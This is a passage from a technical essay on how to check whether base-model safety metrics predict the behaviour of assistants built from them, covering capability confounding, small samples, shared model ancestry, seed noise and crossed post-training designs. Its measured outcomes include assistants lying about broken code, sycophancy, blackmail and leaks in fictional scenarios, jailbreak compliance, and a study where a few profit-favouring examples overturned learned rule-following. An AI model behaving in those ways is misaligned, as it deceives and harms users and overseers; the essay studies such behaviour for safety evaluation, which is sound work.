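Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size. In tests on a leaderboard of 4,395 models, this component always explained at least 73% of the variation, and it tracked size even though the analysis had no size data. Kearns built an alternative that includes size and allows for measurement error. Its average squared error on 19 held-out tasks was 1.156, against 1.473 for observational scaling, but the difference was not statistically significant.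 Using size alone gave a much larger error of 3.561. The components must therefore contain useful information besides size, and a safety study that adjusted only for parameter count would miss much of the variation in capability.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extended the approach to thousands of post-trained models. Because recipes vary so much, they estimated what good post-training can achieve rather than the average score. To do this, they fitted a sigmoid curve below which 98% of scores should fall, given the base model's training compute. When they fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next, the share of new models below it was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve.

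They also found that, across model families, base models' own scores often fell as compute rose, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently. On these benchmarks, training compute predicted a model's potential better than its score before post-training did. A base-model safety metric should also have to predict better than compute does. The 98% curve would be hard to use for safety, because a model that refuses everything could set the safe end, and a developer also needs to know how badly an ordinary recipe can turn out.

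Others have questioned the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that the simple relations needed for extrapolation don't always hold. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on public checkpoints. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked on unfamiliar model families. Researchers have also applied observational scaling to new outcomes, including how well models simulate survey respondents (*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, 2026) and how much they improve at physical tasks over repeated attempts (*Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, 2026). The physical-task study covers only six systems, too few to fit three components with confidence.

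### Adding a safety metric

To adapt the method, an evaluator pairs each public base model with the assistant its developer built from it. The capability scores and the candidate metric come from the base model, and the outcome comes from the assistant. The evaluator then fits two equations, where Mₘ is the candidate metric:

Capability only: Eₘ ≈ σ(α + β·Sₘ)

With the metric: Eₘ ≈ σ(α + β·Sₘ + δMₘ)

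The test is whether the second equation predicts held-out assistants more accurately than the first. A non-zero δ on the models used for fitting is not enough, because an extra predictor nearly always improves the fit to those models. The evaluator should hold out all of a developer's models together, because they resemble one another.

The capability benchmarks must not overlap with the outcome. Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of their components when predicting GSM8K scores. They also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so an evaluator whose outcome is honesty should leave it out. Otherwise the capability equation would already include a safety measurement, and the candidate metric would seem to add less than it does.

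Including very weak models in such a collection can hurt more than it helps. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same models with one judge for harmful content and another for compliance. The two scores agreed better for larger models, perhaps because small models write less coherent answers, which are hard to judge. If so, measurement quality will vary across a collection that spans a wide range of sizes.

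The method can work with a fairly small collection of models if the evaluator chooses them well. Ruan and colleagues reproduced their curves for the prompting techniques with 12 of the 47 models, selected to be as informative as possible about the rest. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models. The selection rule uses only capability scores, so an evaluator can apply it without seeing any safety results and can't be accused of picking models that favour the metric. But the 12 models come from just four families, two of them from Meta, and a safety study needs models from more developers.

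Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on finished assistants. They ranked the models on two safety tests, removed the part of each ranking that a capability score could explain, and correlated what was left. Safety on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreak prompts across 19 models. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so their agreement is not evidence that either measures safety in general. The researchers also did not predict results for held-out models, which is the harder test.

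### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has ten pairs of models from four developers, called North, South, East and West. The two candidate metrics are the misaligned-letter rate on multiple-choice dilemmas and the rate of harmful completions. The outcome is how often the assistant complies with harmful requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, capability is a single number and a straight line replaces the sigmoid, which is reasonable when no rate is close to 0% or 100%. All the numbers are invented.

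| Model | Capability | Misaligned letters | Harmful completions | Assistant's harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 1 | 58% | 62% | 44% |
| North 2 | 2 | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| North 3 | 3 | 34% | 60% | 24% |
| South 1 | 1 | 63% | 38% | 36% |
| South 2 | 2 | 44% | 44% | 26% |
| South 3 | 3 | 27% | 40% | 16% |
| East 1 (held out) | 1.5 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| East 2 (held out) | 2.5 | 35% | 55% | 30% |
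| West 1 (held out) | 1.5 | 55% | 40% | 29% |
| West 2 (held out) | 2.5 | 40% | 45% | 19% |

Among the six models from North and South, the letter rate has a correlation of 0.89 with compliance and the completion rate only 0.43. An evaluator who stopped there would choose the letter rate. Least-squares fits to the same six models give three equations:

Capability only: compliance = 50 − 10 × capability

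With letter rate: compliance = 35 − 7 × capability + 0.2 × letter rate

With completion rate: compliance = 30 − 10 × capability + 0.4 × completion rate

For East 1, capability alone predicts 50 − 15 = 35%, which is 5 points too low. Adding the letter rate gives 34.5%, and adding the completion rate gives 39%. Across the four held-out models, the average error is 5.5 points with capability alone, 6.0 with the letter rate and 2.5 with the completion rate.

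The letter rate correlates with compliance mainly because both fall as capability rises, so it adds nothing useful once the equation includes capability. The completion rate still improves the prediction a good deal. It also correctly predicts that East 1 will comply more often than West 1, and East 2 more often than West 2, although the models in each pair are equally capable.

### When the recipe comes with the base model

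This success could still come from differences between the developers rather than from the base models. North's assistants all comply 4 points more often than their capability predicts, and South's all comply 4 points less often. The completion rate varies among North's three models, but the 4-point gap doesn't change with it. The metric improves the predictions because it indicates which developer made each model.

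Developers who filter harmful text out of their pretraining data may also put more work into safety training. South and West would then have low completion rates because of their filtering and low compliance because of their post-training. The completion rate would predict compliance even if the base model's tendencies had no effect on the assistant. Holding out East and West doesn't reveal this, because filtering and safety training go together at those companies too.

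Adding a description of each recipe to the equation would help only if several developers used the same recipe on different base models, but most use their own. Comparing models from one developer keeps the recipe roughly constant, but those models usually differ mainly in size.

Public collections also contain many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common influence on the scores of all its versions, and controls for it to study how capabilities affect one another. Controlling for the base model is sensible for that question, but it can't validate a base-model metric, because the metric has the same value for every version of a given base model.

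### Giving every model the same fine-tuning

The evaluator can separate the effect of the base model from that of the recipe by ignoring the released assistants and fine-tuning every base model in the same way. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for capabilities in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They suspected that benchmarks rank models inconsistently because some models have seen more material resembling a particular test, so they fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training examples before testing it.

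The study covered 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers trained each model for five epochs at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save compute, they used a parameter-efficient method, which trains only a small number of weights.

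| Measure | Without fine-tuning | With the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between the NQ-Open quiz and other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Ignoring ties, the rise in the average τ means that two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings therefore came from differences in how the models were prepared.

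Measurements taken before the fine-tuning could also predict results after it. The researchers measured perplexity on documents too recent to have been in any model's training data. For base models, the ranking by perplexity had an average τ of 0.78 with the rankings after fine-tuning, compared with only 0.51 for models that had already been instruction-tuned. This is a good reason to start from the base versions, even when the assistants are easier to obtain.

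The procedure needs some changes for safety, because training each model on examples from the safety test itself would probably push every model's rate of unsafe behaviour towards zero and leave no differences to predict. It would be better to train every model on the same general set of instructions, with a modest, fixed number of safety examples. The evaluator should choose the learning rate by how well the model follows ordinary instructions, because choosing it by the safety score would favour whichever rate makes each model look safest.

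In the invented example, the evaluator would fine-tune all ten base models this way and fit the equations again. If the two models in each equally capable pair, such as North 1 and South 1, now complied equally often, the completion rate would have been predicting the developers' recipes. If the gaps between developers remained, they would have to come from the base models, though not necessarily from their tendency to complete harmful text.

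Giving every model the same fine-tuning doesn't remove differences in capability. In the train-before-test study, the first component became more dominant and rose with training compute. The capability-only equation is therefore still necessary.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same training method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much training compute each needed to reach a set safety target. The study fitted this compute to N^α, where N is the number of parameters. For false answers, α was −0.05, so size made almost no difference. For risky answers about the model's own dispositions, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. An adjustment for capability that suits one safety outcome can therefore be wrong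 for another, so the evaluator has to fit it separately for each outcome.

Canale's outcome could also be useful when all the assistants end up with near-zero rates, because two models that both reach the target may have needed very different amounts of training.

### Screening metrics for a matched experiment

A measurement that predicts well across public models can fail among similar ones, as perplexity did. In the train-before-test study, its τ of 0.78 corresponds to ordering about 89% of pairs correctly, among base models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Among Zeng and colleagues' fifty variants of one model, it did worse than guessing.

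The same could happen with a safety metric. Fine-tuning every model identically removes the differences between recipes, but the base models still differ in their data, size, architecture and midtraining. A developer therefore can't use the coefficient δ to work out how filtering their data would change the assistant, and would still need an experiment with matched pairs.

Public models are more useful for choosing which metrics to test in such an experiment. An evaluator with ten candidate metrics could test them all on the same collection, since the same fine-tuned assistants and outcome scores can be used for every metric. Metrics that don't improve on capability as a predictor get low priority. The evaluator then checks the rest on models from developers not included in the selection, because one of ten useless metrics may well look good by chance.

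Metrics that fail the screening should not be discarded altogether. If public base models were all trained on similar amounts of text about AI, for example, a metric that responds strongly to such text would vary little among them. It could do poorly across public models and still predict the effect of adding many stories about well-behaved AI to the training data. If a developer is planning that change, the metric belongs in the matched experiment whatever its screening result.

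## Small samples, shared ancestry and confounding

A matched suite or a public collection rarely contains enough models to measure a correlation precisely. Across the eleven models from Tice and colleagues, the misaligned-letter rates before and after post-training had a rank correlation of 0.79. Another eleven models could easily have given 0.5 or 0.9, even if the metric worked equally well on them.

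### How much eleven models can prove

Analysts usually calculate an interval for a correlation r with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that random errors have roughly the same spread everywhere:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.79 becomes z = 1.07, and eleven models give a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.354. The 95% interval for z is therefore:

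1.07 ± 1.96 × 0.354 = 0.38 to 1.76

Converting both ends back into correlations gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.94. A metric with a true correlation of 0.94 would rank models almost perfectly, while one at 0.36 would be little help. The formula is for Pearson correlations, and rank correlations vary somewhat more from sample to sample. A common adjustment for this multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2), which gives a wider interval of 0.27 to 0.95.

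| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.79 (unadjusted) |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.71 to above 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.70 to 0.85 |

For the six models trained on alignment documents, the rank correlation is −0.14, with an interval from −0.86 to 0.76, so the metric could be useless or fairly good.

The same transformation gives the number of models a study needs. Suppose a metric's true correlation is 0.8 and a developer wants an 80% chance of showing that it is better than 0.5. The two values become z₁ = 1.099 and z₂ = 0.549, and 0.84 is the value from the normal distribution that corresponds to 80% power:

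n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂))² + 3 = 29

Comparing two metrics is harder, because both correlations are uncertain. If the developer tested each metric on a separate set of models, each set would need about 55.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation that disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven assistants, those that best resisted harmful agent tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions. The rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 assistants it was +0.02. The result from seven models was also compatible with no correlation, since Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from −0.94 to 0.22. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as often as would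 be expected from two unrelated rankings of seven models.

### Models from the same family

All these calculations are optimistic because they assume the models are independent. Two models from one developer often share training data, architecture and even weights, so the second adds less evidence than the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. They counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. On the larger one, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.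 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. These questions tested knowledge, and shared ancestry may affect safety behaviour more or less strongly.

A rough formula shows how much evidence a related collection contains. If every family has m models, and F is the share of the variation in a score that lies between families, then:

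effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × F for the metric × F for the outcome)

If 30 models come from six families of five, and 80% of the variation in both scores is between families, the effective number of independent models is 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.8²), or about 8. A developer who planned for 29 independent models would then have, in effect, fewer than the eleven in the matched suite.

An evaluator testing predictions can guard against this by holding out whole families. Removing one family at a time and recalculating a correlation shows how fragile it is. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time from their 18 assistants, the correlation, which was +0.02 for the full set, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also resampled developers instead of individual models to calculate an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.72 between resistance to harmful agent tasks and resistance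 to jailbreaks. Fisher's formula, treating the 19 models as independent, would have given a narrower interval of 0.38 to 0.89.

Biologists face the same problem with species and have a more refined correction for it. Nearly all bats are small and all fly, but a thousand bat species aren't a thousand pieces of evidence that flight goes with small bodies, since they inherited both traits from a common ancestor. To correct for this, a biologist takes two closely related species and subtracts one's traits from the other's. These differences arose after the two species split, so they are independent of what happened elsewhere on the family tree. The biologist then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor and repeats the step until no pairs are left. After scaling each difference by the time it had to develop, the biologist tests whether differences in one trait go with differences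 in the other.

The earlier example of four developers used the first step of this method by comparing changes within each pair. An equivalent approach keeps the original scores and fits a regression in which related models have correlated errors:

outcomeᵢ = a + b × metricᵢ + errorᵢ, with Cov(errorᵢ, errorⱼ) proportional to the history that models i and j share

Correcting for shared ancestry requires a family tree of the models, which developers don't always disclose. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, reconstructed one from the models' outputs alone. They gave each model 128 unfinished passages, sampled 32 continuations of each, and measured how often two models produced the same first four characters. The method recovered most of the known families among 111 open and 45 closed models. It partly mixed up OPT, Pythia and Falcon, and some of those models had trained on versions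 of the same web crawl. A tree can't represent data that developers copy from one another, so it fits models less well than it fits species, which mostly inherit from their ancestors.

Yax and colleagues then used these similarities to predict benchmark scores, leaving out one family at a time. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. Leaving out families therefore does not fully solve the problem, because a metric that only detects which other models a new one resembles can still look predictive.

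A hierarchical model, which is simpler than a tree, splits each score into a part common to the family and a part specific to the member, and estimates a correlation for each part. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses this method to test whether a language's preference for suffixes or prefixes is correlated with where it places words like "in" and "from". The two features were correlated across language families, but the analysis could not determine whether they were also correlated within families. An evaluator with two or three models per developer should expect the same result. That would leave open whether the correlation holds among one developer's models, which is the question that matters most for choosing training data.

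### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed sets a model's random starting weights and the order of its training text, so researchers can measure the effect of chance by changing only the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides models for this, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but the models often got different questions right. Agreement between their individual answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias, but the variation would disrupt a ranking either way.

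Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest model size, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with lower accuracy. If one model in a matched pair came from such a run, a developer could mistake the damage for an effect of the data. The bad runs could be identified from statistics of their weights, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping early would have saved little training.

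An evaluator can run a candidate metric on all ten PolyPythias seeds of one size and calculate the standard deviation. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between two single runs only if the difference exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the misaligned-letter rate were 3 points, the threshold would be 8.3 points. In the matched suite, adding misalignment documents throughout training raised the rate by 6 points when measured before post-training and lowered it by 13 points when measured afterwards. With that threshold, chance could explain the 6-point increase but probably not the 13-point decrease. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so their results can't be used to estimate the real standard deviation, and the PolyPythias estimate may not hold for models more than ten times larger.

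An evaluator who can't afford to repeat pretraining can still repeat post-training with several seeds. Averaging the results across the assistants this produces removes some of the noise in the outcome, but none of the noise from pretraining.

### Correcting for noisy measurements

Random error shrinks a correlation as it shrinks R². Without the squaring, Schultzberg's formula becomes:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of metric × reliability of outcome)

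An evaluator can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its questions in half, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Each half has fewer questions than the full test and is therefore noisier, so if the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full test is 2h/(1 + h).

Most of the tests that Wang and colleagues checked this way had a reliability of at least 0.96. The exception was a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Its two halves had a correlation of only 0.54, which gives a reliability of 0.70. If a metric with a reliability of 0.96 had a true correlation of 0.8 with that outcome, the expected result would be:

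0.8 × √(0.96 × 0.70) = 0.66

Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root reverses the shrinkage, so 0.50 becomes 0.61. The same division applies to the ends of the interval, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more certain.

An evaluator who wants to know whether two tendencies are related should correct for noise in both measurements. To find out how useful a metric is, a developer should correct only for noise in the outcome, because they will have to base decisions on the noisy metric.

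Comparing split halves of a test measures only the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose metric scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across versions of the training data, and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The reliability with respect to seeds is then 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80, even if the test has thousands of questions.

The formula also assumes that errors in the metric are unrelated to errors in the outcome. If one judge model scores both, its mistakes may push the two scores in the same direction and raise the correlation. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Using different judges for the two scores helps, but their errors may still be related, so the evaluator should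 also check a sample against human labels.

### Choosing from many metrics

An evaluator who tries twenty unrelated, useless metrics on eleven models has about a 64% chance of finding at least one with a rank correlation of 0.62 or more in either direction. The chance of finding at least one that reaches 0.79 is roughly 10% with eleven models and about 70% with six.

A study can easily accumulate twenty metrics, because every prompt wording, scoring rule and network layer adds a version. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only the scoring rule and kept the models, test and outcome the same. In the test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The outcome was how often the model avoided blackmail and leaks. Among 18 assistants, after adjusting for capability, the correlation was +0.41 when the score counted safe records correctly identified as safe,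 −0.46 when it counted unsafe records correctly identified as unsafe, and +0.19 for the average of the two. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing these results could have reported either a positive or a negative correlation between recognising risk and good behaviour.

The best protection is to specify one metric fully before seeing the outcome, then test it on new models. When Wang and colleagues added seven assistants, the +0.41 fell to +0.23, below the minimum they had set for continuing. They wrote down their rules before each stage but planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory.

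If an evaluator has already searched through many metrics, a permutation test can show whether the best metric's correlation with the outcome could easily have arisen by chance. The test shuffles the outcome scores among the models, records the highest correlation between any metric and the shuffled scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real correlation is no higher than the typical shuffled one, the search has found no evidence that the metric predicts the outcome. Simple shuffling treats the models as independent, so when models are related, the shuffling has to preserve the family structure. The test can't correct the best metric's correlation, which will usually be too high even if the metric is useful, because the search favours metrics whose correlations were raised by chance.

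### Safety tests that track capability

Testing more independent models reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if a third factor drives both measurements. The most likely third factor is capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how much capability explained the safety scores of models at the time in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

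They combined 14 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 24 base models and 22 chat models. This score explained 72% of the variation in benchmark results between base models and 71% between chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety tests. In the table, a positive number means more capable models tended to be safer.

| Safety test | Base models | Chat models |
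|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, six types of harmful request | −0.54 to −0.41 | −0.37 to +0.24 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | −0.25 | +0.55 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.91 | −0.87 |

More capable base models gave more harmful answers to HarmBench's requests, but after chat training the relationship between capability and harmful answers was weak and varied in direction. Capability can therefore hide a real connection between a base model's tendencies and those of the assistant trained from it. A capable base model may score badly on harmful completions only because it writes usable instructions, and then learn to refuse as well as any other model.

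For truthfulness and sycophancy, capability could instead create a connection between base-model and chat-model scores. In another version of the paper, with 27 base models and 26 chat models, Ren and colleagues report that capability correlated with truthfulness scores at 0.70 for base models and 0.81 for chat models. If capability were the only link between the two stages, truthfulness scores before and after chat training would still have an expected correlation of about 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.57. More capable models were also more sycophantic at both stages, and the same calculation gives 0.44 for sycophancy. A base-model metric for either behaviour has to correlate with the chat-model score more strongly than this before it is evidence that a specific tendency persists. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

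Those models are now old, and the relation seems to depend on which models a study includes. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests to measure capability in assistants from 2024 and 2025. More capable assistants completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44), and capability was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). When the researchers roughly doubled the number of assistants, partly with newer ones, the last two correlations became −0.16 and +0.34. These changes were within the range of chance, so they don't establish a trend, but they make it unwise to reuse an older study's adjustment for capability. The new figures also come from finished assistants, so they can't be used to update the base-model column of the table.

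### A correlation of 0.8 that disappears

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measurements are related among models of equal capability. If M is the metric, T the outcome and C capability, then:

partial r = (r_MT − r_MC × r_TC) / √((1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_TC²))

Suppose the misaligned-letter rate has a correlation of 0.80 with how often the assistant lies about broken code. Both fall as capability rises, with correlations of −0.90 and −0.88. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 between them, which leaves almost nothing for the metric to explain:

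partial r = (0.80 − 0.792) / √(0.19 × 0.2256) = 0.04

With eleven models, the 95% interval for this partial correlation runs from −0.61 to 0.65. Adjusting for capability widens the interval as much as losing one model would. The evaluator no longer has evidence that the metric is useful, but hasn't shown that it is useless.

The adjustment depends on how accurately capability is measured. If the capability score had a reliability of 0.80, its correlations with the metric and the outcome would shrink to about −0.80 and −0.79, and the partial correlation would rise to 0.45. The metric would then appear to add a good deal beyond capability, even though the models had not changed. Knowledge tests may be especially inadequate when the outcome involves long tasks with tools, since they leave out much of the ability that such tasks require.

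Adjusting for capability can also remove a real effect. If a data change makes an assistant safer partly by making it less capable, as may have happened with SafeLM, holding capability constant hides part of its effect on safety. In a matched experiment, the developer should report both the full effect on behaviour and the effect on capability.

### Why perplexity both succeeds and fails

Confounding by size also explains why perplexity predicts fine-tuned performance well across models of different sizes but did worse than guessing among the fifty same-size variants Zeng and colleagues trained.

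Both results can be true. In an invented example, a developer trains two models at each of three sizes, one only to predict the next word and the other to fill in gaps as well.

| Model | Perplexity | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, next word | 20 | 50 |
| Small, with gap-filling | 22 | 54 |
| Medium, next word | 14 | 62 |
| Medium, with gap-filling | 16 | 66 |
| Large, next word | 9 | 74 |
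| Large, with gap-filling | 11 | 78 |

Choosing the model with lower perplexity identifies the better fine-tuned model in 80% of pairs, but it is right for all 12 pairs of different sizes and wrong for all three pairs of the same size. When sizes differ, the larger model has both lower perplexity and the better score. Among models of the same size, gap-filling worsens perplexity but improves fine-tuned performance.

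Perplexity was still informative among the fifty variants, but its usual relation to performance was reversed. When Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on five measurements, it relied more on ordinary perplexity than on two few-shot scores that were more accurate alone. They think the classifier had learned to use the reversed relation. That relation came from a particular mix of training objectives, and a developer who varied only the sources of text might not find it.

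## Testing each base model under several post-training recipes

How well a metric predicts the outcome can depend on the post-training recipe as well as on the choice of base models. For example, a misaligned-letter rate might predict which assistants will lie after supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning of the same base models. An evaluator can test for this with a crossed design, which puts every base model through every recipe.

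### Why every model needs every recipe

Applying three recipes to each of four base models produces twelve assistants. The evaluator can then compare the four models under one recipe, or one model under all three recipes. Released assistants rarely allow either comparison, because most developers use their own recipe.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where language models get their cognitive biases. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning data, and changing the seed made only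 a small difference.

A base model may strongly influence behaviour after post-training even if its own score doesn't predict that behaviour. On one test of belief bias, with a scale from −1 to 1, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03. After each developer's own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. If much of that gap came from the base models, as the crossed runs suggest, their scores before fine-tuning did not predict it.

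### A ladder of recipes

Five recipes would cover the main methods, from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Recipe | What it adds | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Light SFT without safety data | Practice at following instructions | The base model's own tendencies, once it can answer as an assistant |
| SFT with safety data | Examples of safe responses | How readily each base model learns safety from examples |
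| SFT with safety data, then DPO | Rejected responses | The effect of showing the model what to avoid |
| SFT with safety data, then RLHF | Scores for the model's own responses | The effect of learning from its own attempts |
| SFT with safety data, then long RLVR | Many rewarded attempts at checkable tasks | Whether safety survives heavy training with no direct safety signal |

These comparisons work only if little else changes between recipes. The two SFT recipes should have the same number of examples, with safety examples replacing ordinary ones in the second. DPO, RLHF and RLVR should all start from the same SFT checkpoint, which also saves money, and the RLHF reward model should be trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. Commercial recipes usually apply several of these methods in sequence, so developers should also test their own full recipe.

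*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows how much an evaluator could miss by testing only the early stages of post-training. It measured confident hallucinations (false answers given with high confidence) at each training stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The rate was 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR, nearly 14 times the base model's rate. But measurements on one model can't show whether the later stages would change how models rank against each other.

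The effect of a recipe also depends on its data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on two SFT datasets and tracked the models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion during post-training. For one Llama model, SFT on real user conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, while SFT on a synthetic dataset raised it by only 0.01. Preference training on a standard dataset generally changed the models' values less, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers made pairs with clearly different values, preference training did change the models' stances, and the result depended on the algorithm. If the preferred and rejected responses in a DPO dataset are equally safe, training on it is therefore a weak test of whether a base model's safety measurements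 predict its behaviour after DPO.

Reinforcement learning should be tested separately from SFT because a good result after SFT may not carry over to it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites research on reasoning in which models that scored higher after SFT sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning.

### Recording the dose

Models trained with the same method can receive very different amounts of training. For each recipe, an evaluator should therefore report the number of examples, passes through the data and training steps, along with the learning rate. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator should also report the number of responses sampled per prompt.

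*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a run of only 20 RLVR steps on two models, one of which had received extra midtraining. That model kept its lead of about two points on a software-repair test, and both models scored close to what they had after SFT. The paper rightly calls the run too short to measure a gain from reinforcement learning. If such a run were listed just as "RL" in a validation study, readers might conclude that a ranking holds after reinforcement learning, when the training had barely changed the models.

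The number of examples can also mislead, because a few of them may have most of the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign crews to trading ships in a fictional world. During midtraining, some models read about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules and others about dispatchers who maximise profit. After some general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same choice. On test cases where the motives conflict, a 110-billion-parameter model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. Both fine-tuning runs used the same method and number of examples, so a report of the dose has to describe what the data contains.

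A third measure of dose is how far training has moved the model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text:

distance = average of [log p_after(response) − log p_before(response)]

To measure how far post-training has moved a model from its base model, the evaluator samples responses from the trained model, calculates their probability under both models, and averages the difference. Identical models have a distance of zero. The evaluator should use the same prompts for every model and divide by the number of tokens so that long responses don't dominate the average. Some of this distance comes only from learning the chat format, so the evaluator should also measure how far later stages move from the SFT checkpoint.

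Comparisons of post-training methods need to account for how far each method moves the model from its starting point. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four existing assistants on mathematics and programming, and tested 15 aspects of alignment before and after. SFT changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for RLVR. But the ordinary SFT had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they added such a penalty, based on KL divergence, to SFT for two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3. Some of the difference between SFT and RLVR may therefore reflect how far each moved the model, although even SFT with the penalty preserved alignment less well than RLVR did.

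### Separating the base model from the recipe

A simple statistical model divides each result from a crossed design into five parts. If i is the base model, j the recipe and k the training run, then:

outcomeᵢⱼₖ = μ + Bᵢ + Rⱼ + (BR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean. The base effect Bᵢ is how much better or worse base model i does than the average base model, averaged over all the recipes. The recipe effect Rⱼ is the same quantity for recipe j, averaged over all the base models. The interaction (BR)ᵢⱼ is the effect specific to that combination of model and recipe, and ε is noise from one run to the next.

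Suppose base model A produces an assistant that lies about broken code 10% of the time after SFT and 30% after reinforcement learning, while model B's assistant lies 20% of the time after either. The overall mean is 20%, and so is the mean for each base model. The means for the two recipes are 15% and 25%. The estimated interaction for A after SFT is its result minus its base model's mean, minus its recipe's mean, plus the overall mean:

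10 − 20 − 15 + 20 = −5 points

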